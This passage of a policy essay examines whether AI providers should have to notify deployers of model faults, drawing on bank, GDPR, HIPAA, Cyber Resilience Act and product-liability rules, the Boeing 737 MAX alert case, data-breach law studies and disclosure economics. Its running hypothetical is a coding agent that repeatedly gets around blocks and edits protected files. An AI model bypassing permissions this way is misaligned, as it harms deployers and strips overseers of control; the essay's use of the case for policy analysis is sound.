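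The four-hour test would also miss much of what matters about a model. Suppose a bank's supplier uses the coding agent to maintain the bank's ledger. The supplier must tell the bank if the agent corrupts the ledger and the service stops for a morning, but not if the agent keeps getting around a block while the service runs normally. The rule also exempts scheduled maintenance, testing and software updates that the supplier has already told its customers about, as Taft's *Final Rule Regarding Security Incident Notification Requirements* explains. Anyone drafting an AI rule should be careful about copying that exemption, because an announced update is likely to change a model's behaviour.

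Troutman Pepper expected the bank rule to have a limited effect, because most contracts already required notice, often for less significant incidents. A similar duty on AI providers would probably change more, since their standard terms promise notice only of personal data breaches.

### Product security

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", both hardware and software. Its Article 14 duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its technical requirements, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They also cover products already on the market, whereas the AI Act exempts many existing high-risk systems.

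According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the manufacturer must inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users about certain vulnerabilities and incidents that affect the product's security. The duty applies to a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It applies to an incident only if the incident is "severe", which includes one that could impair the product's ability to protect important data or functions.

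The deadlines for notifying authorities are much more precise than those for notifying users. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists an early warning to authorities within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later. For users, Article 14 requires notice only "after becoming aware". The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but the article on fines does not apply until December 2027.

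If a manufacturer fails to inform users in time, the Act also lets national cybersecurity teams inform them where this is necessary and proportionate, according to a compliance guide from Sorena. None of the other laws discussed here gives an authority this role. A similar power would be useful if an AI provider reported an incident to the AI Office but didn't tell its customers.

The notice should cover what users can do to protect themselves and, where appropriate, come in a form that software can process. A business with a dozen models could then automatically discard notices about versions it doesn't run. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says that manufacturers inform users according to risk and need not disclose the problem publicly. Without public disclosure, attackers should find it harder to learn from the warnings. Manufacturers owe this duty to users no matter who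 sold them the product. The hospital group that bought the coding agent through a cloud platform would therefore be entitled to a warning, although the manufacturer would still have to find the group.

It is unclear how far the Act covers AI models. A coding agent that customers install on their own computers probably counts as a product, along with the remote model it needs to work, but access to a model over the internet with nothing to install probably does not. Even for an installed agent, the vulnerability category fits poorly because it requires a malicious actor, and the agent found its detours without one. The incident category fits better, because an agent that edits protected files has arguably impaired the protection of important data. The provider could reply that the protection was part of the customer's system, not the product.

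### Warnings after a sale and the learned intermediary

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts. The American Law Institute's influential summary of it, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), makes a seller liable for harm if a reasonable seller would have given a warning after the sale. A reasonable seller would do so if it meets four conditions:

- It knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
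- It can identify those it should warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Under this duty, a supplier must warn its customers when it knows of a substantial risk and that risk outweighs the burden of warning them. It must do so within a reasonable time, but there is no fixed deadline. If it fails to warn them, a court can award damages only after someone has suffered harm. Not every state recognises the duty.

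The coding agent's provider meets the conditions fairly well. It knows about the detours and can email its direct customers, who can withdraw permissions in minutes. But courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product", and they generally refuse product liability damages for purely financial losses, which would make up most of the payments firm's losses.

A seller may also be able to satisfy its duty by warning someone other than the person at risk. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company usually needs to warn only the prescribing doctor, who understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether the drug suits them. Courts use "intermediary" for anyone between the manufacturer and the person at risk, which would include a deployer.

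If the doctrine applied to AI, the provider would not have to warn every merchant whose payments the agent's code handles. But it would have to warn the payments firm adequately to keep the doctrine's protection, just as a drug company must adequately warn doctors.

A deployer is partly like a doctor, because it chooses where to use the model and knows the people who may be affected. But doctors train for years and can read the results of drug trials, while the two-person web studio has no comparable training, and even the payments firm's engineers can't examine a model that runs on the provider's servers. Doctors also decide patient by patient, whereas a deployer may grant an agent access once, after which the agent takes thousands of steps without further approval. The hospitals with the triage system are closer to the medical case, as long as a nurse can overrule each ranking.

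The rules for industrial materials may fit better. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave it to a buyer to warn others if the supplier has warned the buyer or the buyer is sophisticated enough to know of the danger already. In both cases, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. By this standard, an AI provider could not just notify a cloud platform and assume that the hospital group would hear. It also could not excuse its silence by pointing to a customer's expertise, because even an expert customer would not already know about a fault the provider had just discovered.

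### The Boeing 737 MAX alert

Boeing knew for more than a year that an alert did not work on about 80% of 737 MAX aircraft before it told the airlines. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure its angle to the oncoming air. If their readings differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, the message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear on the pilots' displays. When it appears, a sensor is probably faulty, and the airspeed and altitude readings may be wrong too. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard.

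The US House Transportation Committee traced the fault to July 2015. Boeing's software supplier, Collins, accidentally made the alert depend on an angle-of-attack dial that Boeing sold as an option while correcting a different display problem. Boeing tested and accepted the correction without noticing the side effect.

Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An internal review found no adverse effect on safety, and the company postponed the repair to a software update planned for 2020. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to the delay. That October another employee argued for a bulletin to let pilots know "what they may be missing". A colleague recommended a less urgent notice to airlines, because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue and pilots had no procedure to follow for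 it. Boeing drafted that notice but never sent it. In August 2018 it supplied the Indonesian airline Lion Air with a flight manual that still described the alert as working.

On 28 October 2018, maintenance engineers fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor whose readings were 21 degrees off. On the next flight, the pilots received several other warnings, and a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to the false readings, but they managed to land. Engineers in Jakarta then worked on the airspeed system and an electrical connector, but left the sensor in place. The aircraft crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, found that the conditions for the alert had been met but that it did not appear.

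By then about 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert. Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the crash. On 6 November, some fifteen months after the discovery, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that listed the alert among the signs of a faulty sensor, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". An airline could easily have taken this as a remark about optional equipment. In April 2019, Boeing publicly acknowledged in its *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that the alert should have been standard and had not been "activated as intended". Press reports had already revealed the problem, and a second MAX had crashed in Ethiopia.

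It is uncertain whether an earlier notice would have prevented the Lion Air crash. KNKT found that the missing alert denied the pilots valid information and reduced their awareness of the situation. A notice would not have made the alert work, but the engineers in Jakarta would have known that a missing alert did not mean the sensor was working, and they might have checked it. Even a working alert would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down. The House Transportation Committee was very critical of Boeing but accepted that the company's handling of the alert may not have directly endangered any aircraft.

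Boeing said in its defence, in its *Press Statement*, that it had followed its standard process and that senior leaders didn't know about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA largely accepted this. Its head, Steve Dickson, wrote in January 2022 that Boeing had classified the fault as "non-safety" under an approved process and had told the customers who had opted for the alert. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), two leaders of the House committee, replied that Boeing had told no customers until after the crash. Dickson's wording is also odd, because airlines could opt only for the dial. If he meant the airlines that had bought the dial, he was describing customers whose alert worked.

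The case suggests that severity alone is a poor basis for notification. Even after a fatal crash, Boeing in December 2018 and an FAA board in February 2019 reviewed the fault and concluded that it was not a safety issue. So a duty to notify airlines of "safety issues" would probably not have made Boeing send a notice in 2017, even if Boeing had followed it to the letter. A duty to correct what it had told its customers would have required one, because the manual described an alert that most aircraft did not have. Similarly, if the provider promises in its documentation that the coding agent respects file permissions, it could owe its customers a correction as soon as it learns otherwise, without first deciding how dangerous the agent's workarounds are.

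### Who decides whether an incident matters

Boeing decided for its customers that the fault didn't matter. The laws above differ in how they divide such decisions between supplier and customer. The table's last column shows whether each law, as it stands, would require a warning about the coding agent.

| Law | What the supplier decides | What the customer decides | Would it cover the coding agent? |
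|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Whether a personal data breach has occurred | How risky the breach is, and whether to tell the regulator | Only if the agent causes a personal data breach |
| HIPAA business associate rule | Whether a breach has occurred, including whether it can show a low probability of compromise | How to respond and inform patients | Only if the agent exposes health information |
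| US bank service provider rule | Whether its service is materially disrupted for four hours, or likely to be | Whether the disruption is serious for the bank | Only if it disrupts a covered service to a bank |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Whether the incident is severe, and which users to inform | What to do about it | Arguably, if customers install the agent |
| Post-sale duty to warn | Whether a warning is reasonable, subject to a court's later view | What to do about it | Arguably, if it injures someone or damages property |

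Leaving the decision to the provider would work badly in the coding agent case. The provider knows about the fault but not what each customer lets the agent do. If it judges by its typical customer, who uses the agent for something harmless, it may consider the fault minor, and it has a commercial interest in doing so.

The GDPR avoids this problem by leaving the risk assessment to the customer. That works because a data breach is usually easy to recognise, even for a company that doesn't know what the data means. Model misbehaviour is harder to recognise. Without a threshold, a cautious provider might send thousands of useless notices, while a less cautious one could send none by calling each incident an ordinary error.

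A deployer also needs more information from its supplier than a data controller does. The hospital can judge how sensitive a leaked file is by reading its own copy. The payments firm knows what is at stake if the agent tries another detour, but it cannot tell from its own logs how likely that is. A notice that left the decision to the deployer would have to include what the provider knows about when and how often the behaviour occurs.

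The bank rule seems the best starting point, because each side judges what it can observe. In an AI version, the provider could decide whether the model has done something that a restriction was meant to prevent, and whether the versions its customers use could do the same. Each deployer would then decide whether this matters, given the permissions it has granted the model. The provider's second judgment is the weak point. A bank's service provider can measure a four-hour outage, but an AI provider may have seen the behavior only once, in a test, and not know whether it will happen again.

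HIPAA's presumption could help with such doubts, because the provider would have to notify deployers unless it could demonstrate that the risk was low. But its effect would depend heavily on which risk the provider had to assess. Boeing could probably have demonstrated that the missing alert posed little risk to safety, since the FAA later agreed with Boeing on this, but it would have had much more trouble demonstrating that airlines did not need to know their manuals were wrong.

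## What studies of data breach notification laws found

Every American state requires organisations that lose personal data to tell the people affected. These laws are probably the best evidence on whether a duty to notify reduces harm, because states adopted them at different times and economists have compared the results. Identity theft seems to have fallen modestly in the early years, but the later evidence is unclear, and researchers disagree about whether the laws reduced breaches. The findings apply only partly to AI, because most notices went to consumers rather than businesses.

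### Why the states make a useful comparison

California's data breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all 50 states had one. Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers could treat the rollout as a natural experiment, comparing states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

The comparison would be misleading if states passed laws because identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found no sign of this. States with a lot of identity theft did not adopt laws earlier or pass them faster. The time between filing a bill and putting it into effect ranged from about two to 30 months, and much depended on chance. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's law, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital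 signatures".

Spillovers between states are a more serious problem. A state's law protects its residents wherever the firm is located, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data must notify them. If the retailer improves its security because of California's law, its customers in Oregon benefit too. States without a law may therefore have gained from other states' laws, in which case comparing them with states that had a law would understate the effect.

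Researchers also have to decide what to count, and counts of reported breaches can mislead them because a notification law itself produces many of the reports. Suppose 100 firms in a state lose data each year and 20 of them report it. After the state passes a law, firms improve their security and only 80 lose data, but 60 of them report it. Recorded breaches have tripled even though actual breaches have fallen by a fifth.

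For this reason, Romanosky and his co-authors counted the identity thefts that consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Victims file these reports, so a notification law does not create them directly, but it could increase their number if people who receive a breach notice become more likely to notice and report a theft. To check for this effect, the researchers adjusted for the number of times two newspapers in each state mentioned identity theft, and the result did not change.

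Identity theft is also an imperfect measure because much of it has nothing to do with breaches, as when thieves steal wallets or post. Even a law that prevented all breaches would leave most identity theft in place. One survey cited by Romanosky and colleagues attributed 35% of identity fraud to information that businesses controlled. In another, 12% of victims traced the theft to their dealings with a firm, and 56% did not know the cause.

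### Two ways of comparing states

The simplest method is difference-in-differences. Kesari illustrates it in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) by comparing identity theft reports per 100,000 people in Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, and New Mexico, which had none until 2017.

| State | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (law) | 92.5 | 89.0 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law yet) | 83.0 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
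| Difference between the changes | | | −8.0 |

Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 to 89 reports per 100,000 people after the law, while New Mexico's rose by 4.5. If Colorado's rate had risen by the same amount without the law, it would have reached 97, so the estimated effect is a reduction of eight reports per 100,000.

The estimate depends on that "if". The two states can start from different levels, but without the law their rates would have had to move in parallel. Researchers usually check whether they did so in the years before the law. They also use many states and years together, typically with an equation of this form:

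identity theft in state *s* at time *t* = *β* × (1 if the state has a law, otherwise 0) + state effect + time effect + other factors + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California's size, and the time effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country, such as a new kind of fraud. The coefficient *β* then measures the average change that accompanies a law.

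A second method, synthetic control, is useful when no single state followed the same trend as the state that adopted a law. It compares the adopting state with a weighted average of several others. A synthetic Massachusetts might be 50% one state, 30% another and 20% a third, with the weights chosen to match Massachusetts's identity theft rate in the years before its law. The estimated effect is the difference between the real and synthetic rates after the law.

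Kesari used a version of this method designed for laws that start at different times. It balances matching each state against matching the average of all the states. The method depends heavily on pre-treatment fit, which is how closely the synthetic and real states match before the law starts. If the synthetic Massachusetts was already drifting away from the real one, a later gap is weak evidence of the law's effect.

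### The effect on identity theft

The best-known estimate, by Romanosky and colleagues, is that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. They found no significant effect in a 2008 draft. In a later version, they used data from 2002 to 2009, by which time 45 states had laws, and found a fall of 5.7%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.7% to 9.8%. The version published in 2011 put the fall at 6.1%.

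The later draft divided the eight years into half-years, which gave 800 observations across the 50 states. It adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other laws against identity theft. It also adjusted for reports of other kinds of fraud, as a rough measure of crime unrelated to breaches. The result depended somewhat on how the researchers measured identity theft. When they used reports per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of all reports, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant.

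Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7% as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data include identity theft of every kind. If data from businesses accounted for 35% of all identity theft, a 5.7% overall fall would mean that breach-related theft fell by about 16%. That is a large effect for laws that worked mainly by making firms send letters, which consumers often ignored. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered. So either firms also improved their security or the true effect was near the lower end of the range.

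The effect may also have been temporary. Identity theft was about 3% lower a year after a law took effect, but there was no significant change at six or 18 months. The researchers suggest that people may have taken more precautions at first and then stopped paying attention to notices.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) tested the finding over a longer period. They found a statistically significant fall of about 5% for 2005 to 2010, close to the earlier estimate. For 2005 to 2019, the estimated fall was about 3% and not statistically significant. They conclude that the laws did little to reduce the misuse of data in the longer term.

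That conclusion is a little too strong, because their standard error implies a range from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 2%, which includes the 6% fall in the earlier study. The effect may have faded, or it may have continued at a size that is hard to distinguish from zero. Kesari's data from 2000 to 2020 show an average fall of 5.6% after a state's first law, though his method does not produce a conventional confidence interval.

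### The effect on breaches and security

Vaaler and Greenwood mainly asked whether firms had fewer breaches after states passed notification laws. They compared the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2005 to 2019, using records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California non-profit that collects breach reports from governments and the press. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or records exposed.

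The researchers found no significant fall in hacks or employees' mistakes when they examined each separately, or in breaches at firms outside the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Laws that let consumers sue did no better than others. To deal with the reporting problem, the researchers repeated the analysis with healthcare breaches, which firms report to the federal government, and then without breaches whose records came from state attorneys general. Neither analysis showed a significant effect.

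Vaaler and Greenwood call most of these results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data rule out a meaningful effect. The estimates are too imprecise to support this very well. The estimate for the number of breaches is compatible with anything from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. For the number of records, the range runs from a fall of about 70% to more than a fourfold increase.

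The word "precise" comes from the study's definition of a meaningful effect, which is 36% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. The number of exposed records varies so much (one breach may expose a hundred people and another a hundred million) that a law that reduced it by 80% would not have had a meaningful effect by this definition. It is safer to conclude that the study did not detect a fall than that there was none.

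Research on individual firms has been more favourable to the laws. A difference-in-differences comparison found significantly fewer breaches after notification laws took effect, particularly at firms that relied on sensitive customer data or had many digital assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to correct weaknesses in their IT controls. Better reporting should have made breaches appear more common, so it cannot easily explain the fall. Firms might have concealed more breaches or looked for them less, but that would not explain why they were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise.

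### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A law could reduce identity theft without preventing any breaches, if people who receive a notice freeze their credit. It could also lead firms to strengthen their security without much reducing the number of successful attacks, since attackers improve too.

A law's effect also depends on when the state adopted it. When the first states adopted laws, few firms had procedures for handling breaches. By the time Alabama and South Dakota adopted theirs in 2018, national firms had been complying with other states' laws for over a decade, so one more law probably changed little. Averaging early and late adopters would then understate the effect of the early laws.

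By the later years, there were also few states without a law left for comparison. In Vaaler and Greenwood's analysis of exposed records, about 85% of the statistical weight came from comparing states that had just adopted a law with states that already had one. Such comparisons can mislead if a law's effect changes over time. They used another estimator designed to avoid this problem and still found no fall, which makes the problem less worrying but does not make the estimate more precise.

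Some of the remaining difference in results may come from whether the studies used state-level or firm-level data. A single huge breach can make up most of a small state's total for a year. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse may also count all the records from a national breach in the state where the firm has its headquarters, even if most of the victims live elsewhere. Firm-level data avoid some of this noise and can show whether the firms with the most to lose changed the most.

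Together, the studies are consistent with a modest benefit that was larger in the early years. The evidence on whether firms took more care is mixed but on balance suggests some improvement.

### Which provisions seemed to work

State laws differ in whom firms must notify, how quickly and about what. Kesari estimated the effect of each provision separately. The table also shows how closely the synthetic states matched the real ones before the provision took effect. Lower numbers mean a closer match, with zero being perfect.

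| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Mismatch, average of all states | Mismatch, individual states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any notification law | −5.6% | 0.113 | 0.337 |
| Firms must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% | 0.073 | 0.420 |
| Firms must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% | 0.021 | 0.562 |
| The law sets a fixed time limit | −9.3% | 0.459 | 0.448 |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% | 0.026 | 0.250 |
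| Firms must disclose the loss of encrypted data if the key is lost too | −11.5% | 0.030 | 0.247 |
| Firms may not exempt low-risk breaches | +4.9% | 0.011 | 0.060 |

Most laws exempt encrypted data, because a thief cannot read it. But many did not say whether the exemption still applied if the thief also took the key, and some firms may not have sent notices in such cases. The encryption provision closed this loophole and had the largest estimated effect. California's legislators expected a rule of this kind to work mainly by encouraging firms to encrypt their data, rather than by producing more notices.

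The impressive-looking time-limit result has by far the worst average match. It also compares having any fixed limit, usually 45, 60 or 90 days, with a general duty to avoid unreasonable delay, so it cannot show whether 72 hours would be better than 60 days.

Kesari's method gives no ordinary margin of error for any of these figures, so he assigned imaginary laws to random states at random times. He repeated this 500 times and checked how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the one estimated for the real laws. That estimate lay close to the edge of the random results, which suggests that it was not just noise. The test doesn't show how large the effect was.

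The regulator result depends on a few states. In Arizona, reports fell by an estimated 100 or more per 100,000 people, about nine times the average. When Kesari removed poorly matched states, the estimated effect of notifying a regulator dropped from about 10% to 6%. When he removed only the extreme states, it was still above 8%. A reduction seems likely, but 6% is the more cautious estimate.

States often adopted several provisions at once, and better matching would not separate their effects. Florida introduced notice to a regulator, notice to credit agencies and a time limit on the same day in July 2014. Hawaii's first notification law took effect on 1 January 2007 together with four of the provisions in the table. Kesari's model adjusts for the population's age, education, race, internet access and use of credit cards, but not for the other provisions. The estimates for regulator notice,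 credit agency notice and the time limit may therefore partly measure the same effect, so adding them up would be wrong.

### The puzzle of low-risk breaches

Most states let a firm skip notification if it investigates a breach and concludes that harm is unlikely. In states that did not allow this exemption, identity theft reports rose by 4.9% (last row of the table). This is the most surprising result in the table, because one would expect the exemption to help firms hide serious breaches.

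Kesari doubts that the extra notices caused the thefts. He suggests that the exemption may improve security, because a firm must investigate a breach to qualify for it. New Jersey, for example, requires firms to record their reasoning in writing and keep it for five years. The investigation may reveal weaknesses, and a firm that can investigate properly probably has better security to begin with. Firms may also try to limit the damage a breach can do so that they can avoid an embarrassing notice.

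Kesari also considers a simpler explanation, that more notices made more people aware of identity theft and led them to report it. In that case, reports would have risen even if theft had not. He finds little evidence that notices increase reporting, since reports fell after states adopted their first laws. But notices could still have led to some extra reporting if theft fell by more than reports did.

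The synthetic states matched the real ones very closely here, but there were few real states to match. Kesari lists eight jurisdictions without the exemption. He left out California for lack of earlier data, and Washington, DC, changed its law only in 2020, the last year of the study. That leaves six states: Georgia, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Tennessee and Texas.

Researchers disagree about which states have this exemption. Vaaler and Greenwood's summary of the laws shows none in about 20 jurisdictions, including New Jersey, but Kesari quotes New Jersey's exemption. The analysis includes so few states that reclassifying two or three could change the result.

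An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about the exemption for low-risk breaches. Using an ordinary regression on data up to 2015, they found more identity theft where laws included this exemption, encryption rules or time limits. Like Kesari, they found less identity theft where firms had to notify regulators and credit agencies, and where consumers could sue. Kesari attributes the differences in results to his longer study period and different method.

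His method is better suited to finding causes, because states that already had a lot of identity theft may have chosen different provisions. Still, two studies of the same laws should agree on at least the direction of an effect before anyone relies on it. They agree about regulators and credit agencies, but the evidence is too weak to settle whether firms should have to disclose low-risk data breaches, let alone low-risk AI incidents.

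### Whether customers punish firms

The theory of deterrence assumes that disclosure harms a firm, most obviously by driving away customers, but there is little sign that customers leave. Romanosky and colleagues cite Ko and Dorantes (2006), who followed firms for four quarters after a security breach. The breached firms performed worse overall than firms without a breach, but their sales rose significantly by comparison.

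Romanosky and colleagues note that the retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, yet its quarterly profits had risen by 47% a year later. They also cite a study that found share prices fell by an average of 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach, but that the fall was short-lived.

Consumers have reason to stay with a firm after a breach, because their bank usually refunds fraudulent payments and they can't tell whether a competitor has better security. If the laws did make firms take more care, lost sales were probably not the reason. Firms also had to pay for letters, call centres and credit monitoring, and they risked investigations. In 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with state attorneys general over a data breach. The risk of investigation may help explain why notifying a regulator had a larger estimated effect than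 notifying consumers alone, though regulators may also have been better at warning people.

### What carries over to AI

The case for applying these findings to AI rests on several assumptions, some sounder than others. The soundest is that recipients will act on a notice, though consumers often don't. In one FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices, and Kesari cites estimates that between 9% and 30% of people accept free protection services when firms offer them. Consumers who do act get only limited protection, because the thief already has their data. A credit freeze, for example, stops a thief from opening new accounts but not from using existing ones.

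A notice to a competent deployer should prevent more harm than a notice to a typical consumer. There are fewer deployers, many employ engineers, and they can act on the cause of the problem as well as its consequences. The payments firm, for instance, could cut off the coding agent before it did further damage. The two-person web studio is more like a consumer, and it might ignore a technical notice that did not tell it what to do.

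Kesari's result for credit agencies offers some support for notifying experts. A credit agency can watch for suspicious applications for millions of people, much as the payments firm can check all its merchants' accounts. But this result also had the worst match for individual states. Consumers were notified too, so the result does not show that notifying an expert alone is enough.

A duty to notify is less certain to make AI providers more careful. Breach laws deter carelessness partly because contacting people is expensive, and a large breach can require millions of letters. An AI provider could email 3,000 deployers for almost nothing, so the deterrent would have to come from regulators or the deployers.

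Deployers have more reason than a shop's customers to punish a supplier, because they may bear the losses from a faulty agent and nobody refunds them automatically. But some cannot easily switch. A business that has spent a year testing its product with one model would have to repeat much of that work with another, and the hospital group can choose only from the models its cloud platform offers. A competitor's model may also have the same fault.

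Even so, a provider can lose revenue from a deployer that stays. Providers often charge by use, so a deployer that stops the agent from touching live systems will probably pay less. The precaution therefore also penalizes the provider, an effect with no real parallel in retail breaches. Economists have used formal models of disclosure to study the incentives that determine how far this would encourage providers to prevent incidents rather than avoid discovering them.

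Deterrence also works better when firms know what to do. The encryption provision had the largest estimated effect, and encryption is a well-understood precaution that a firm can buy. AI providers have no equally reliable way to make a model respect its restrictions. They can do more testing and monitoring and limit what their agents can reach, but a careful provider may still have an incident. For AI, notification would probably do more good by helping deployers protect themselves than by making providers more careful, although the evidence on data breaches does not clearly favour either mechanism.

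Model faults also spread differently from data breaches. A fault affects every deployer using that version of the model at the same time, whereas a breach at one shop usually leaves other shops' customers unaffected. An early notice is therefore more valuable for a model fault, because it can reach most deployers before any harm, while most breach notices reach people whose data has already been lost. A late notice is also worse, since all the deployers remain exposed during the delay. And if thousands of businesses disable the same agent on the same afternoon, some may have no staff ready to do its work.

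Shared faults also make a future AI notification law harder to evaluate. The breach studies could compare thousands of firms across 50 states, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and they sell the same models almost everywhere. If New York required these companies to notify deployers, they would probably send the same notice to deployers in Texas, so Texas could not serve as a control group.

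There is also no obvious outcome to measure. The FTC has collected identity theft reports in roughly the same way for two decades, but nobody has a comparable series for harm from faulty models. Counting the incidents providers disclose would repeat the old mistake, because the count would rise as soon as the law took effect. Researchers would need a measure that does not depend on providers' honesty. They might run the same tests on each new model before and after the law takes effect, or use deployers' logs to measure how quickly deployers restrict a faulty agent.

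A regulator could make this easier by planning the evaluation before the duty begins. Kesari recommends that privacy regulators consider randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. Withholding a warning from half the deployers would be hard to justify, but a provider could send everyone the essential facts and randomly vary the format, for example by giving some deployers a list of log entries to search for. Comparing how many in each group checked their logs would show within weeks, rather than years, whether the list helped.

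## Why a provider would disclose or stay silent

A provider may have reason to disclose a fault even without a legal duty if customers know it has something to tell them, because they would assume the worst if it kept quiet. With AI models, customers usually don't know. A legal duty to disclose helps if concealed incidents are likely to come out or if the penalty for concealment is large, but it can also give providers a reason not to look for faults.

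### Why silence might not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. Customers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label gives no number, customers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they conclude that the box holds exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number.

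The same reasoning could apply to coding agents. Suppose every provider has scored its agent from 0 to 100 on how reliably it respects restrictions, and customers know these scores exist. A provider that scores 95 will publish its score. Customers then think less of the providers that haven't published, so one that scores 85 publishes too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling.

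Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes anything the salesman omits is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. Grossman's requires that customers can check the seller's statements afterwards at no cost.

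AI providers meet these conditions poorly. A deployer can't easily check a provider's claim that an agent bypasses restrictions in one session out of 100,000, and it rarely knows what the provider's engineers have found.

### When silence is safe

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the managers have any news, so they can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or has nothing to report.

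An invented example shows how this lets providers hide bad news. Suppose an agent's faults will cost a customer between $0 and $90,000 a year, with every amount equally likely, and a provider must cut its price by the amount customers expect the faults to cost them. Three-quarters of providers have run tests that reveal the true cost, but customers can't tell which ones. Providers that find a cost below $60,000 will disclose it, and those that find a higher one will stay silent.

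In this example, half of the silent providers have never run the tests, and their agents' faults cost customers $45,000 on average. The other half have run them and are hiding faults that cost $75,000 on average. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume a cost of $60,000. Therefore, a provider that knows its faults will cost customers $85,000 does better by saying nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe such firms as riding "on the coattails" of firms that don't know their own risks.

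Silence about incidents is probably even safer for providers than in this example. Most providers have nothing to report in most weeks, so customers have little reason to be suspicious when a provider is silent. They would have more reason if they knew that an investigation was under way. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, presents a model in which firms disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Requiring providers to announce when they open an investigation might therefore make them more willing to share the results.

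Firms may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure is enough to stop unravelling, and that a higher cost leads firms to withhold more (Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Suppose all providers in the example have run the tests, and customers know it, but disclosure costs $10,000 per customer in legal advice and support calls. Providers with faults that cost more than $70,000 would then stay silent. Customers would assume that a silent provider's faults cost $80,000, the average for that group, so a provider with faults that cost $75,000 would lose $85,000 by disclosing but only $80,000 by staying silent.

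Verrecchia found that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise. This is a problem for incident notification, because a provider's earliest and most useful warning is often based on a vague suspicion.

Customers may also be less sceptical than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold information and receivers had to guess what it was. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Deployers rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn what a provider withheld. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* presents a model in which even a small fraction of buyers who always assume that a product is safe reduces firms' incentive to disclose.

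### The condition for disclosure under a duty

A duty to notify deployers adds a penalty for silence. Let *D* be what disclosure costs the provider, *q* the chance that a concealed incident comes out anyway, and *F* the extra penalty for having concealed it. A provider that discloses pays *D*. A provider that conceals pays nothing if the incident stays hidden, and *D* + *F* if it comes out. Disclosure therefore pays when

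*D* ≤ *q*(*D* + *F*)

This is the same as requiring *F* to be at least *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*, or *q* to be at least *D*/(*D* + *F*).

Suppose that telling 3,000 businesses about the coding agent's detours would cost its provider $10 million, mostly in lost usage and claims for damages. If the provider conceals the incident and it comes out anyway, the provider loses the same $10 million and also pays a penalty. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must be at least $90 million for concealment to cost as much as disclosure on average. If the penalty is only $1 million, the chance of discovery must be about 91%.

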